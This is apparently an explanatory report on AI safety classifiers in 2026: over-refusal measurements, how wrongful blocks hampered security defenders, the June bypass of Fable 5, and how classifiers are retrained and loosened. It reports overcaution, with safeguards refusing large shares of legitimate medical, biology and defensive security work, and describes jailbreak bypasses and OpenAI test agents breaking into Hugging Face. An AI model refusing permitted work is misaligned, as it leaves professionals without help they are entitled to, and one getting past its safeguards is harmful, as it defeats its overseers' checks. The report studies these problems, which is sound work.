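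Okonkwo and colleagues couldn't determine from outside whether the classifiers caused the refusals, but the evidence suggests that they did. On one benchmark, 87% of the refused questions came back with no text at all, as happens when a classifier stops a request before the model starts writing. The researchers were puzzled that requests never fell back to Opus 4.8, but on Anthropic's programming interface developers have to switch fallback on.

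| What the tester counted | Source | Share refused or sent to fallback |
|---|---|---:|
| Professional work tasks | Artificial Analysis | 2% |
| Sessions at launch | Anthropic | Under 5% |
| Intelligence Index tasks | Artificial Analysis | About 8% |
| Medical licensing questions | Okonkwo and colleagues | 17.4% |
| Long agent tasks | *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* | About 35% |
| Academic questions in eight subjects | *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* | 36% |
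| Biology and cybersecurity questions | *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* | Nearly 100% |
| Rare-disease cases | Okonkwo and colleagues | 99.4% |

The benchmark figures don't refute Anthropic's, because benchmarks contain far more hard science than ordinary traffic and should therefore have higher rates. But a hospital or biology department choosing a model in June 2026 would have learned much more from the bottom rows than from the launch announcement.

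### Why Fable 5.1's over-refusal rate is so low

Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 on harmless requests about sensitive subjects, covering 16 policy areas in seven languages. According to the system card, the model declined 0% of them on the programming interface and 0.34% with the instructions that Anthropic adds in its Claude.ai app. These figures measure refusals by the model itself, though readers could easily mistake them for the classifiers' false-positive rate.

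Anthropic ran this test without the additional safeguards it applies in production, including the classifiers. The result is therefore the main model's over-refusal rate, and it would be the same however many biology questions the classifiers blocked. Fable 5 scored 0.01% and 0.59% on the same test, even though its classifiers were blocking questions about giraffes at launch.

Tests with the safeguards switched on gave very different results. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that refusals remained frequent on tasks close to biology and cybersecurity. On a test of command-line tasks, 23 of 267 tasks (8.6%) needed help from a fallback model, and counting those as failures lowered the score from 85.02% to 79.03%. LatchBio's *When it answers, Fable 5.1 is strong* reports refusals on all of its long biology tasks and on nearly all tasks in its biosecurity and therapeutics benchmarks.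 Anthropic may well have meant to block the tasks that involve dangerous features of pathogens, such as how viruses escape immunity, but that is less likely to explain the refusals on therapeutics tasks.

Together, the results suggest that the main model will answer almost any harmless question and that the classifiers cause most of the wrongful refusals. Training the model to be more helpful would therefore do little for a biologist whose questions the classifiers block.

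### Benchmarks for over-refusal

Researchers first measured over-refusal with harmless questions that sound dangerous. XSTest, from 2023, has 250 safe prompts, such as one asking how to kill a Python process, that is, stop a running program. OR-Bench, from 2024, used language models to produce tens of thousands of similar prompts. In the same year, Meta's CyberSecEval 2 introduced a false refusal rate, the share of harmless cybersecurity requests that a model declines.

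These benchmarks made it harder for a developer to look safe by refusing everything. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), a study of safety training in many languages, found that OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b resisted nearly all attacks but refused many harmless requests in every language tested. The early benchmarks were less informative about professional work, because few security engineers mostly ask harmless questions that happen to contain an alarming word.

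*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 2,390 real requests from a US college competition in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. The requests came from the defenders, so all of them were legitimate. The models refused 12.2% overall, with large differences between tasks.

| Defensive task | Share refused |
|---|---:|
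| Making systems harder to attack | 43.8% |
| Analyzing malware | 34.3% |
| Assessing vulnerabilities | 22.7% |
| Responding to an incident | 18.9% |
| Analyzing logs | 0% |

The models refused 30.5% of requests that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of the rest. They also refused 21.8% of requests that said the work was authorized, compared with 11.6% of those that didn't. Part of that second gap could arise because people mention authorization when a task is sensitive, so the researchers rewrote the refused requests without it. The refusal rate then fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. The models may have learned to treat claims of authorization as a warning sign because attackers often make them falsely.

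The rates are out of date because the three models are from 2024. The researchers also counted vague, generic advice as a refusal, which raises the total. They measured what the models wrote, so the results concern over-refusal by the main model and provide little evidence about separate classifiers.

*CyberDualEval*, from November 2026, is the best current test of classifiers on defensive work. Saebo and colleagues took 430 known flaws from real software and security competitions and made three requests for each: one to find and explain the flaw, one to write a proof of concept, and one to build a working exploit. They treated all the requests for explanations as safe and all the requests for exploits as risky, and divided the requests for proofs of concept according to the expert ratings. This gave 587 safe requests and 703 risky ones in total.

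Five of the seven closed models refused every risky request. They also refused between 28% and 62% of the safe ones, including all 157 low-risk proofs of concept. A rule that answered every request to explain a flaw and refused everything else would have done slightly better than the best of them, GPT-6 Astra. This suggests that the safeguards' decisions depend on the type of request and hardly at all on how dangerous a particular answer would be. Claude Opus 4.8 even refused a larger share of the low-risk proofs of concept (93.0%) than of the high-risk ones (75.8%).

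Of the closed models' 5,614 refusals, 99.5% came from the provider's separate filters or a switch to a fallback model, and the rest came from the main model. These refusals may not all have been false positives. A company whose policy blocks every proof of concept would say that its filter worked correctly on the 157 low-risk ones. That defense doesn't cover requests to explain a flaw, and ordinary code review depends on such explanations. Claude Opus 5.5 answered only 37.6% of the safe requests, so it must have refused almost half of the requests for an explanation.

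A late block wastes the user's time and money, and it may not prevent the harm. Opus 4.8 processed an average of about 247,000 tokens before a refusal, whereas GPT-6 Astra nearly always refused at once. In 12 cases, all on risky requests, Opus 4.8 or the smaller GPT-5.6 Terra had already saved a working proof of concept or exploit when the filter stopped it. An early block wastes less of a legitimate user's time and money, but the filter has to decide based on less of the work.

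### What security professionals lose

The best-documented loss from wrongful blocking came during a break-in in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing got into Hugging Face's systems. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its security team wanted to use leading commercial models to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 actions. The team had to submit the intruder's real commands and exploit code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests.

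The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own computers. The team finished the analysis in hours, when it would usually take days. Hugging Face doesn't name the models that failed, but *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, another DeepLearning.AI article, identifies them as Claude Opus and Fable. An episode like this would probably appear in the provider's statistics as a few blocked requests, with no further requests after them.

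Being blocked hurt Hugging Face less than it might have, because the company had the staff and hardware to run a large model itself. Running the model privately also kept stolen credentials out of other companies' hands, which would have been a reason to prefer it even if no filter had blocked its requests. The company said its experience was not an argument against safeguards on commercial models, and it advised defenders to have a capable model of their own ready before an attack.

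*The safety penalty* (Bianco, 2026), by David Bianco, who writes for Cisco's security research group, Talos, uses its title phrase for the delay caused when safeguards designed for the public obstruct legitimate security work. Each refusal sends an analyst back to doing the job by hand, and time lost during an attack can't be recovered. An attacker can avoid the delay by choosing a model without such restrictions. Bianco notes that most organizations couldn't have changed models as quickly as Hugging Face did.

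Cisco Talos sells incident-response services, so it has a commercial interest in persuading companies that they are unprepared. Bianco also gives no figures for how often refusals delay real investigations. Still, the advice to record refusal rates and keep an alternative model ready is sound. If many security teams published their refusal rates, they would also help provide the breakdown by profession that developers' averages lack.

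Other practitioners describe the same problem. Krell told SC Media that a response to fast, automated attacks can't depend on models that refuse to examine the evidence. SANS, which trains security staff, wrote that the refusals were the part of the Hugging Face case that security chiefs would recognize first. These opinions are informed by experience, but people who had no trouble with the safeguards had less reason to comment. Markovic (2026) reports that attackers have also tried to trigger AI safety filters to hinder defenders.

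Test results also reflect the push toward open models. In *CyberDualEval*, three open models completed between 62% and 68% of the safe tasks that could be checked, more than any closed model, largely because they agreed to more of them. Opus 5.5 succeeded on 78% of the safe tasks it agreed to do, but it agreed to so few that its total was lower. The open models also completed about 60% of the risky tasks, so attackers who switch to them get help too.

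Fallback helps less with this in security than elsewhere. CyberScoop's *Anthropic’s new model is Mythos on a leash* reports that Opus 4.8 scored about 5 out of 16 on a test of writing exploits, while Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model of Fable 5's class, scored close to 10. Opus 4.8 could reproduce nearly 80% of known flaws in a set of open-source programs without its safeguards, but only 1% with them. A defender who needs to reproduce a flaw to confirm it is real may therefore get no useful help from either model.

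### The reply that everyone would have had a weaker model

One argument for a wide safety margin is that Anthropic would otherwise have held Fable 5 back and left everyone with Opus 4.8, and it applies here too. Even a security engineer who was interrupted in 60% of sessions got the better model in the other 40%, and could choose Opus 4.8 from the start when an interruption would cause serious problems.

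This answers the complaint that Fable 5 made people worse off in June 2026, but it doesn't show that so many wrongful blocks were necessary.

The reply also depends on the older, less restricted option staying as it was. In *CyberDualEval*, Opus 4.8 answered more than 55% of the safe security requests, while the newer Opus 5.5 answered 37.6%. A defender who follows the recommended upgrades within the Opus line can therefore get a more capable model that helps with fewer legitimate tasks. Krell's solution of staying on Opus 4.6 works only while Anthropic still offers that model.

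## Retraining a classifier after a bypass

When a developer learns that someone has bypassed its classifier, it usually retrains the classifier to recognize the method. The new version may also block legitimate requests that resemble the bypass. Anthropic faced this problem in June 2026, when a bypass of Claude Fable 5 led the US government to restrict the model and Anthropic to withdraw it for more than two weeks.

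The developer first has to find out about the bypass, reproduce it and judge how serious it is. It then generates variants, retrains the classifier on them, and tests the new version on the bypass and on ordinary traffic before releasing it. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes this cycle at Sangfor, a Chinese security company that sells a safety classifier.

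### Finding and confirming a bypass

Developers learn about many bypasses from other people. Sangfor's security team collects new techniques from customers, research papers and online forums, as well as from its own red teaming. After the events of June, Anthropic opened a program on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit bypasses of Fable 5. It also said it was creating a team to watch key reporting channels around the clock.

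A criminal who finds a bypass won't report it, and the classifier has already failed to stop it, so developers need another way to detect it. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic does this. After each answer, the system prompts the main model to assess the safety of the conversation, including what kind of harm is involved, how urgently a person should review the conversation, and why. This takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation.

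At a false-positive rate of 1%, Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. Agreement with another classifier doesn't prove accuracy, and a bypass that works on the main model might also distort its assessment. Still, Anthropic says that since June the method has revealed large-scale misuse that its other methods missed, and has helped it improve its other classifiers.

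At Sangfor, a person must confirm each failure before retraining starts. This takes about two hours, including writing a description and collecting at least 30 examples. Without the human check, an attacker could feed the system misleading examples and corrupt the next version of the classifier.

Reproducing a bypass also helps the developer judge how much it helps an attacker. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a proposal from the Washington think tank CNAS, calls for a standing US government process that would reproduce each reported bypass and test it on other companies' models. If weaker models give the same answers without a bypass, there is less reason to rush out a fix.

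### Why one example isn't enough

A classifier trained only on the reported prompt may learn its exact wording, which an attacker can easily change. The developer therefore has a language model write many variants that use the same method for different harmful purposes. The classifier can then learn to recognize the method.

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested this approach before Anthropic published its Constitutional Classifiers. They used six kinds of bypass to attack three language models, each protected by a separate input classifier. They gave the defense one successful example of each kind, and a language model then generated up to 1,000 variants of each for training.

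Retraining the classifier on these variants reduced the attack success rate by 99.6% for new attempts of the same kinds and by 93.6% for modified versions that it had not been trained on. Filters that searched for fixed text patterns also did well against the original attacks, but their effectiveness fell much more when the attacks changed.

The gain came from the variety of the examples and not just their number. The researchers also tried repeating each original example until the training set was as large as the one with 1,000 variants. Attacks then succeeded 12% of the time on average, compared with about 1.3% when the classifier was trained on all the variants. Using a more capable model to write the variants also helped, but less consistently.

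Retraining still comes after the first successful attack. Peng and colleagues note that it suits harms that require a long series of exchanges, because the developer may have time to notice and fix the bypass. It is inadequate if a single answer can cause a disaster. An attacker who knows how the developer generates variants may also be able to design a bypass that the variants don't cover.

### Why the test on ordinary traffic matters

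A retrained classifier can block every variant of a bypass by becoming stricter about everything. To prevent this, Peng and colleagues adjusted the threshold to keep the refusal rate close to the original system's. They then measured refusals on WildChat, a collection of real questions people had sent to ChatGPT. Refusals rose only slightly, which suggests that the classifier had become better at recognizing the attacks.

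The result may be too favorable. The new classifier was trained on examples from WildChat and the original probably was not, so some of the improvement may come from training on that collection. The researchers also used questions that had passed filters for inappropriate content, so probably few of them involved the kind of security work that a classifier is most likely to block by mistake.

Ming and colleagues found a case in which testing only on harmful requests would have hidden the need for retraining. Sangfor's existing classifier caught 97.4% of harmful requests that used a new bypass technique, but it also blocked 66.9% of harmless requests written in the same style. After retraining, it caught 97.7% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocked 1.7% of the harmless ones.

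Sangfor does this by generating harmless examples along with the harmful ones, about 4,000 in total for each new threat. For a new bypass technique, it rewrites harmless requests in the style of the attack, so that the classifier doesn't treat the style as a sign of harm. For a new harmful subject, the harmless examples all concern that subject. When Sangfor trained the classifier to block help with illegal gambling, for instance, it included texts that discouraged gambling.

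The existing classifier then classifies each example eight times. Sangfor keeps every example with a wrong or uncertain result, plus some of the easy ones. In the gambling test, a classifier trained without the easy examples caught 89.9% of harmful requests and wrongly blocked 8.8% of harmless ones. A classifier trained with them caught 98.9% and wrongly blocked 1.5%.

The new version goes live if its F1 score reaches 95 on the new threat and falls by no more than 5 points on any earlier one. Otherwise, the system trains it further or generates new data. A full round takes 16 to 24 hours, compared with 40 to 90 hours when Sangfor's staff did most of the work by hand. Between April and June 2026, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. It failed twice on an attack in a language with little training data, and people took over.

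These are impressive results from a system in commercial use, though some of the researchers work for the company that sells it. The release test is also weak because it uses an F1 score, which, like precision, depends on the base rate, and the base rate is much lower in real traffic than in most tests. Sangfor's classifier kept roughly the same scores on six general benchmarks over six rounds of retraining, but a customer can't tell from those scores how many ordinary requests each new version will wrongly block.

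Automatic detection can also miss threats that look ordinary. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) introduced a classifier that updates itself when it detects unusual inputs. After these updates, the classifier kept a median F1 score of 85% on familiar prompts. In the comparison by Ming and colleagues, it adapted well to new bypass techniques but scored only 18.8 on one kind of political misinformation, because the texts looked like normal traffic and never triggered its detector.

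### The June 2026 bypass of Fable 5

The bypass that caused Anthropic the most trouble also produced work that looked ordinary. Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday, June 9. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Amazon called administration officials on Thursday night about a bypass its researchers had found. At least five other companies contacted officials that evening or the next morning.

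On Friday, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5, without explaining the threat. A letter imposing export controls followed at about 5:30 p.m., and users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

Export controls normally restrict what a company can send abroad, but they also cover giving technology to foreign citizens inside the United States. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic now needed a license to give any foreign person access to the models, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

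Anthropic says the Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security, read the report at Anthropic's request. In the company's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. She says Fable 5 repaired the code, and the researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing the repairs. She considers this normal defensive work.

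Amazon has given little explanation. A spokesperson told Axios that governments often ask for the company's advice on security risks and that it doesn't disclose those discussions. Kahn (2026) notes in *‘Fix this code’* that it was unclear why Amazon had tested the safeguards or when it first contacted Anthropic. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, which makes its role harder to interpret.

The administration objected mainly to Anthropic's response. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the company had dismissed the bypass as isolated when it should have fixed it or paused access. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau that administers export controls, later told Congress that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks. According to S&P Global (2026), he also confirmed that there had been no interagency review and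 said the law didn't require one for such a letter.

About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the order. They wrote that models of this class are good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good" at it. CyberScoop reports that Senator Mark Warner questioned whether national security was the real motive, given the administration's hostility toward Anthropic.

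Anthropic's later tests supported the experts' view of the report. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit demonstration.

This is good evidence that the answers in Amazon's report gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere, but it doesn't show everything the bypass could have done. Publicly known and deliberately planted flaws may be fairly easy to find. With harder code, the same bypass might have let Fable 5 find flaws that weaker models would miss. An administration official told Axios that other models weren't a national security threat because they fell short of the level set by Mythos, so the government may have been more worried about what the bypass could do on harder code than about the answers in the report.

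A direct test would apply the bypass to code with well-hidden flaws and compare Fable 5 with weaker models. Neither side appears to have published one.

On June 26, the government allowed a group of US organizations to use Mythos 5 again. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced on June 30 that "the controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn," as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. The broadcaster DW, citing a letter seen by Reuters, reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and address them proactively. Fable 5 returned on July 1 with a retrained classifier.

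### Minor, narrow and universal bypasses

Anthropic distinguishes three kinds of bypass by scope. A minor bypass produces answers within the safety margin or sometimes slightly beyond it. A narrow harmful bypass produces one specific kind of dangerous help. A universal bypass works across a whole class of harmful requests.

Anthropic put all the bypasses of Fable 5 reported by June 30 in the minor category. This seems right for finding and repairing known flaws. The exploit demonstration is harder to classify, because Anthropic's policy is to treat writing exploits as high-risk and try to block it. That answer went beyond the safety margin for this type of task, but the gain to an attacker was trivial, since even a small model could write the same code.

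### What "over 99%" covers

Anthropic says the new classifier blocks the specific technique in Amazon's report in "over 99% of cases." In the remaining cases, it says, the model may provide information that isn't detailed enough to help an attacker.

The announcement doesn't give the number of attempts, describe the test set, or specify whether a "case" is one request or a whole session. By the rule of three, supporting a rate of 99% would take about 300 independent attempts without a failure. Anthropic could easily have run that many, but readers can't check whether it did.

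A larger problem is that the figure covers only one technique. In the experiments by Peng and colleagues, retraining reduced the attack success rate to 0.4% of its original level for the kinds of attack the classifier had seen, but only to 6.4% for modified versions. Anthropic may have done better, because it had more resources and a more recent classifier, but its announcement gives no rate for modified versions of the Amazon technique.

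New bypass techniques keep appearing. CNAS reports that in February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute developed a much stronger automated method for finding bypasses, and that two months later it found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* cites a mathematical proof by Apostol Vassilev, a US government scientist, that no finite set of safeguards can stop every possible attack. The proof doesn't cover how hard the remaining attacks are to find, which retraining can change.

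Anthropic also reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tested the safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong." This is useful outside support, but CAISI's judgment covered both the old and new safeguards, so it doesn't show how much the retraining improved them. Resilient Cyber writes that CAISI verified the 99% figure, but Anthropic's announcement doesn't include that claim.

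### The cost to programmers

Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. It gave no figure, but even a small increase could affect many people. Suppose programmers send 1,000,000 requests, of which 20 use the bypass. If retraining raises the false-positive rate from 0.5% to 0.6%, the classifier will wrongly block about 1,000 more requests to stop at most 20.

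Moussouris wrote in June that Anthropic couldn't meaningfully fix the behavior, and predicted that any attempt would weaken the model for defense. After Fable 5 returned, she argued in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that this had happened, because coding and debugging requests now fell back to Opus 4.8. She also pointed out that most of the affected organizations would never qualify for access to Mythos.

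Her prediction was partly right. Anthropic blocked the technique, by its own measure, but it also confirmed the harm to defenders. It gave no figure for that harm, so we can't tell whether it was minor or serious.

The increase in wrongful refusals was predictable because the bypass had got the model to do borderline defensive work. When Sangfor trains its classifier on gambling, the harmful and harmless examples contain different requests, so the classifier can learn to tell them apart. With the Amazon bypass, an attacker and a programmer may both want the model to repair the same code. Retraining can't separate identical requests, so the classifier will block almost all of them or almost none, depending on the threshold.

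A more precise classifier might allow the repair and block only the exploit demonstration. That would preserve much, but not all, of the model's value to programmers. Moussouris notes that defenders also need tests to confirm that a repair works, and a test that triggers a flaw can look much like an exploit. Anthropic said it would keep refining the classifier to reduce false positives, and later loosened some of these restrictions.

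### A scale for the severity of bypasses

The dispute in June was partly about how serious the bypass was, and there was no accepted way to measure this. In July, Anthropic proposed the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which scores a bypass on four axes. It is developing the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

| Axis | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools can do the same | Expert-level help with potentially severe consequences |
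| Breadth | Works on a single software flaw | Works on many targets or types of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | Needs skilled prompting and many retries | Works almost at once, with little skill |
| Discoverability | Takes months of specialist work and remains secret | Already public or very easy to find |

The sum of the scores gives a level from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives an example of CJS-4, a publicly shared prompt that turns off a model's safety behavior for many offensive tasks. An attack example copied from common tutorials rates CJS-0.

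Anthropic can raise the calculated level but can't lower it. It might raise the level if, for instance, a narrow bypass reveals a critical flaw in widely used software, or if no fix is likely soon. This discretion is needed because a dangerous bypass can score low on some axes. A secret technique that finds only one flaw gets no points for breadth or discoverability, but that flaw could still be disastrous.

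Capability gain matters most, because a bypass that scores zero on it is rated CJS-0 whatever its other scores. In Anthropic's example, a bypass that revealed the Log4Shell flaw in December 2021 would have been serious, but the same answer today is rated CJS-0 because every scanner detects the flaw.

By this standard, the Amazon bypass would also score CJS-0 if judged only by the answers in the report, since weaker models could match them. Someone who believed the same method could uncover much harder flaws would score it higher. The scale would have helped Anthropic and the government identify this disagreement, but they would still have needed to test the method on harder code to resolve it.

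CNAS had proposed a similar scale a week earlier, also with four axes. One axis, which Anthropic's scale lacks, is whether a bypass works only for single questions or also for long tasks that a model carries out as an agent. This axis seems useful because an agent can complete much more of an attack.

Resilient Cyber compares Anthropic's proposal with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. Security teams came to rely too heavily on those ratings when deciding what to fix first, even though the ratings don't account for whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or how important the affected system is. A bypass rating could have the same problem, because the same method is much less serious when it tricks a customer-service chatbot than when it tricks an agent that can change a company's live systems.

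Resilient Cyber also argues that AI companies shouldn't control the scale used to judge their own products. It suggests handing the scale to a body such as OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes software security standards. OWASP is already developing a broader scoring system for AI flaws, and the article's writer discloses being a founding member of that project. Independent control would have been useful in June, when Anthropic and the government each had reasons to favor a particular rating.

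Anthropic already refers to the scale when it reports on its own models. In late November 2026, it still described the scale as an early draft, and no other company appears to have adopted it.

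## Retraining a classifier to block fewer legitimate requests

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it promised in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* to reduce false positives as quickly as possible. Retraining after the June bypass increased them. Anthropic has since loosened the safeguards three times. It reported that they intervened about 85% less often after the August change for biology, about 60% less often after the September change for cybersecurity (Fable 5.1), and about 55% less often after the November change for both (Fable 5.2). However, a classifier can block fewer requests without getting better at distinguishing harmful requests from legitimate ones.

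### Three ways to cut blocks

Training a classifier to distinguish harmful requests from legitimate ones more accurately is the only change that eases the trade-off itself, because the classifier can then block fewer legitimate requests without missing more harmful ones. Anthropic's two-stage design is probably an example. It refused fewer requests than the company's 2025-style classifiers and seemed at least as robust.

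The developer can also change its policy to allow a kind of request it used to block. Both professionals and attackers then get answers they couldn't get before. This may be the right decision if the old policy was too strict, but it doesn't make the classifier more accurate.

Finally, the developer can narrow the safety margin by raising the threshold, which takes no retraining. In the invented service with 1,000,000 requests, moving from the medium setting to the lenient one cuts total blocks by 89%, from about 5,095 to 580, a larger reduction than any Anthropic has reported. It also raises the number of harmful requests missed from 5 to 20.

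Most real updates combine these changes, so the size of the fall doesn't show how much the classifier has improved.

### The biology update of August 2026

Anthropic deliberately blocked almost all biology requests when it launched Fable 5, because its tests suggested the model could give someone developing a biological weapon help they couldn't find elsewhere. Anthropic says waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the general release by weeks or months.

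Over several weeks that summer, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in much more detail. It consulted experts inside and outside the company, generated new training data from the revised rules and retrained the classifier. Sharma and colleagues had found in 2025 that a detailed list of harmless topics reduces wrongful blocks.

In Anthropic's testing, the update reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% across its products. Fable 5 could now usually answer questions about lab results, symptoms and biology coursework, and it could help doctors with more clinical tasks. Requests involving virology, toxicology or molecular design still went to a less capable model. By August that model was Claude Opus 5, which had replaced the older Opus 4.8 used at launch, so a wrongful block may also have been less of a problem for the user than before.

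Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 still wasn't usable for professional biology research or drug development, so the refusals that LatchBio recorded on therapeutics tasks in September may have been intended. The August update would have helped biology students a great deal but drug developers very little.

The 85% figure also gives a rough idea of how imprecise the launch classifier was. Of every 1,000 biology requests it blocked, the new classifier would block about 150. If the other 850 were all harmless, at most 15% of the launch classifier's blocks were correct, even counting every block on dual-use research as correct. If some of the 850 were harmful, the launch classifier was somewhat more precise, but the new one misses harmful requests that it caught.

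Anthropic says the 85% fall came both from the classifier getting better at detecting subtle differences between harmless and dual-use requests and from moving the boundary so that fewer harmless requests are blocked. It doesn't say how much each change contributed.

Some evidence suggests that raising the threshold wouldn't have been enough. In *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, the test from June, the launch safeguards blocked school biology questions more often than virology questions. If the scores followed the same pattern, a higher threshold would have released virology questions first. Allowing the school questions while still blocking virology would then require a classifier that ranked requests differently. However, the test was small, and the pattern could be due to chance.

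We know less about how the update affected the blocking rate. Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content. That wording allows for some misses, and the 85% figure doesn't measure how many there were.

Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, calls the update a rewrite, not a removal. She reports that the over-blocking had become a running joke, and that one observer quipped after the update that Fable 5 "still refuses to answer how babies are made". *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* describes the classifier only as it was in June, and its anonymous tester warned that Anthropic could retune the classifier at any time without changing the model. Asking the same 120 questions after each update would be a better check than anecdotes, because it would show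 directly how the treatment of harmless questions had changed.

### Source code and compiled programs

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) presents the September changes partly as a response to customers' complaints about safeguards. The main cybersecurity change was to policy. Fable 5.1 lets anyone look for flaws in source code, the text programmers write, but still blocks searches for flaws in compiled programs, the machine-readable files users install.

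Anthropic's reason is that people who look for flaws in compiled programs are more often attackers, who don't have the source code, than people who work from the source. Companies that sell software usually keep its source code private, so having it is some evidence that a person is authorized to work on the program. A classifier can also detect whether a user has submitted source code or a compiled program, but it can't detect intent or authorization.

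The rule fails in some cases. Attackers can download the source of an open-source program, and defenders sometimes have only the compiled version, for example when they check a supplier's product before installing it. Anthropic accepts that some people have innocent reasons for analyzing compiled programs, but blocks this work anyway.

Anthropic had already tried the new policy on Opus 5. According to that model's system card, its safeguards matched Fable 5's except that they allowed searching source code for flaws. Anthropic considered Opus 5 better than Opus 4.8 at cybersecurity but well behind Mythos 5 at exploiting flaws, so a mistake in the policy would have been less dangerous with Opus 5.

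Test results in the Fable 5.1 system card help explain why Anthropic then extended the policy to a stronger model. In one test, models with their safeguards off had to find a flaw in up-to-date open-source software and start building an exploit for it. Mythos 5.1, the same model as Fable 5.1, found a flaw in 78.7% of trials and Opus 5 in 79.4%. But Mythos 5.1 took control of the program on 17 targets, while Opus 5 did so on 4. In a test on the Firefox browser, Mythos 5.1 wrote working exploits in 98.0% of trials and Opus 5 in 52.4%.

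By this measure, allowing flaw finding on Fable 5.1 gives attackers little that they can't already get from Opus 5, but allowing exploits would give them much more. The argument is partly circular, because Anthropic chose to allow flaw finding on Opus 5. The test may also miss differences between the models on harder-to-find flaws.

### Measuring the change in Fable 5.1

Anthropic measured the new policy with its test of flaw-finding requests from real traffic. The classifiers should block requests in the set involving compiled programs and now allow those in the set involving source code. Fable 5.1 blocked fewer of the source-code requests than Fable 5, and about as many as Opus 5. Claude Sonnet 5 is the only model in the comparison that Anthropic names as not blocking every compiled-program request.

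Testing on both sets is much more informative than counting blocks, because a classifier that had simply become more lenient would also have allowed more requests about compiled programs. But Anthropic changed the policy on source code between the two models. Some of the requests that Fable 5 blocked and Fable 5.1 allowed were therefore correctly blocked under the old rules, so the fall in blocks isn't all due to greater accuracy.

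Defensive coding, which includes writing secure code, patching known flaws and responding to attacks, is a clearer test of wrongful blocking because Anthropic always meant to allow it. On the sample of defensive sessions from Opus 4.7 and 4.8, Fable 5.1 blocked significantly less than Fable 5 but more than Opus 5. Anthropic credits the revised policy for part of the improvement over Fable 5. The policy probably helped because looking for flaws in source code closely resembles ordinary debugging, so a classifier that no longer has to stop those searches blocks less debugging by mistake.

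Meanwhile, Fable 5.1's classifiers caught every example in Anthropic's test of harmful cyber requests, and the model was about as robust as Fable 5 against Anthropic's automated attacker. Together, these results are fairly good evidence that the September update eased the trade-off for defensive coding. However, Anthropic ran the tests itself, and the harmful examples no longer include finding flaws in source code.

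Anthropic deliberately kept a wide safety margin for Fable 5.1 because it is more capable than Opus 5, and Fable 5.1's safeguards still trigger more often than Opus 5's. Users who do mostly defensive work may therefore be better off with Opus 5.

How far false positives fell also depends on how they are defined. In August, Anthropic counted harmless requests blocked within the safety margin as false positives. In the September system card, it defines false positives as uses that the classifier "is not intended to block". This definition could exclude harmless requests within the margin, since Anthropic blocks them on purpose. A developer that stopped counting these requests could report fewer false positives without changing what its classifier blocks.

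### Reading the 60% and 85% figures

When Anthropic launched Fable 5.1, it reported that false positives in cybersecurity had fallen by about 60%, and that cybersecurity interventions per session for users of Claude Code, its coding tool, had fallen by about the same amount, according to *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), a post on a software developer's blog. The intervention figure includes correct blocks as well as false positives.

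If the classifier still made every correct block, total interventions would fall by less than false positives:

fall in all blocks = share of old blocks that were wrongful × fall in wrongful blocks

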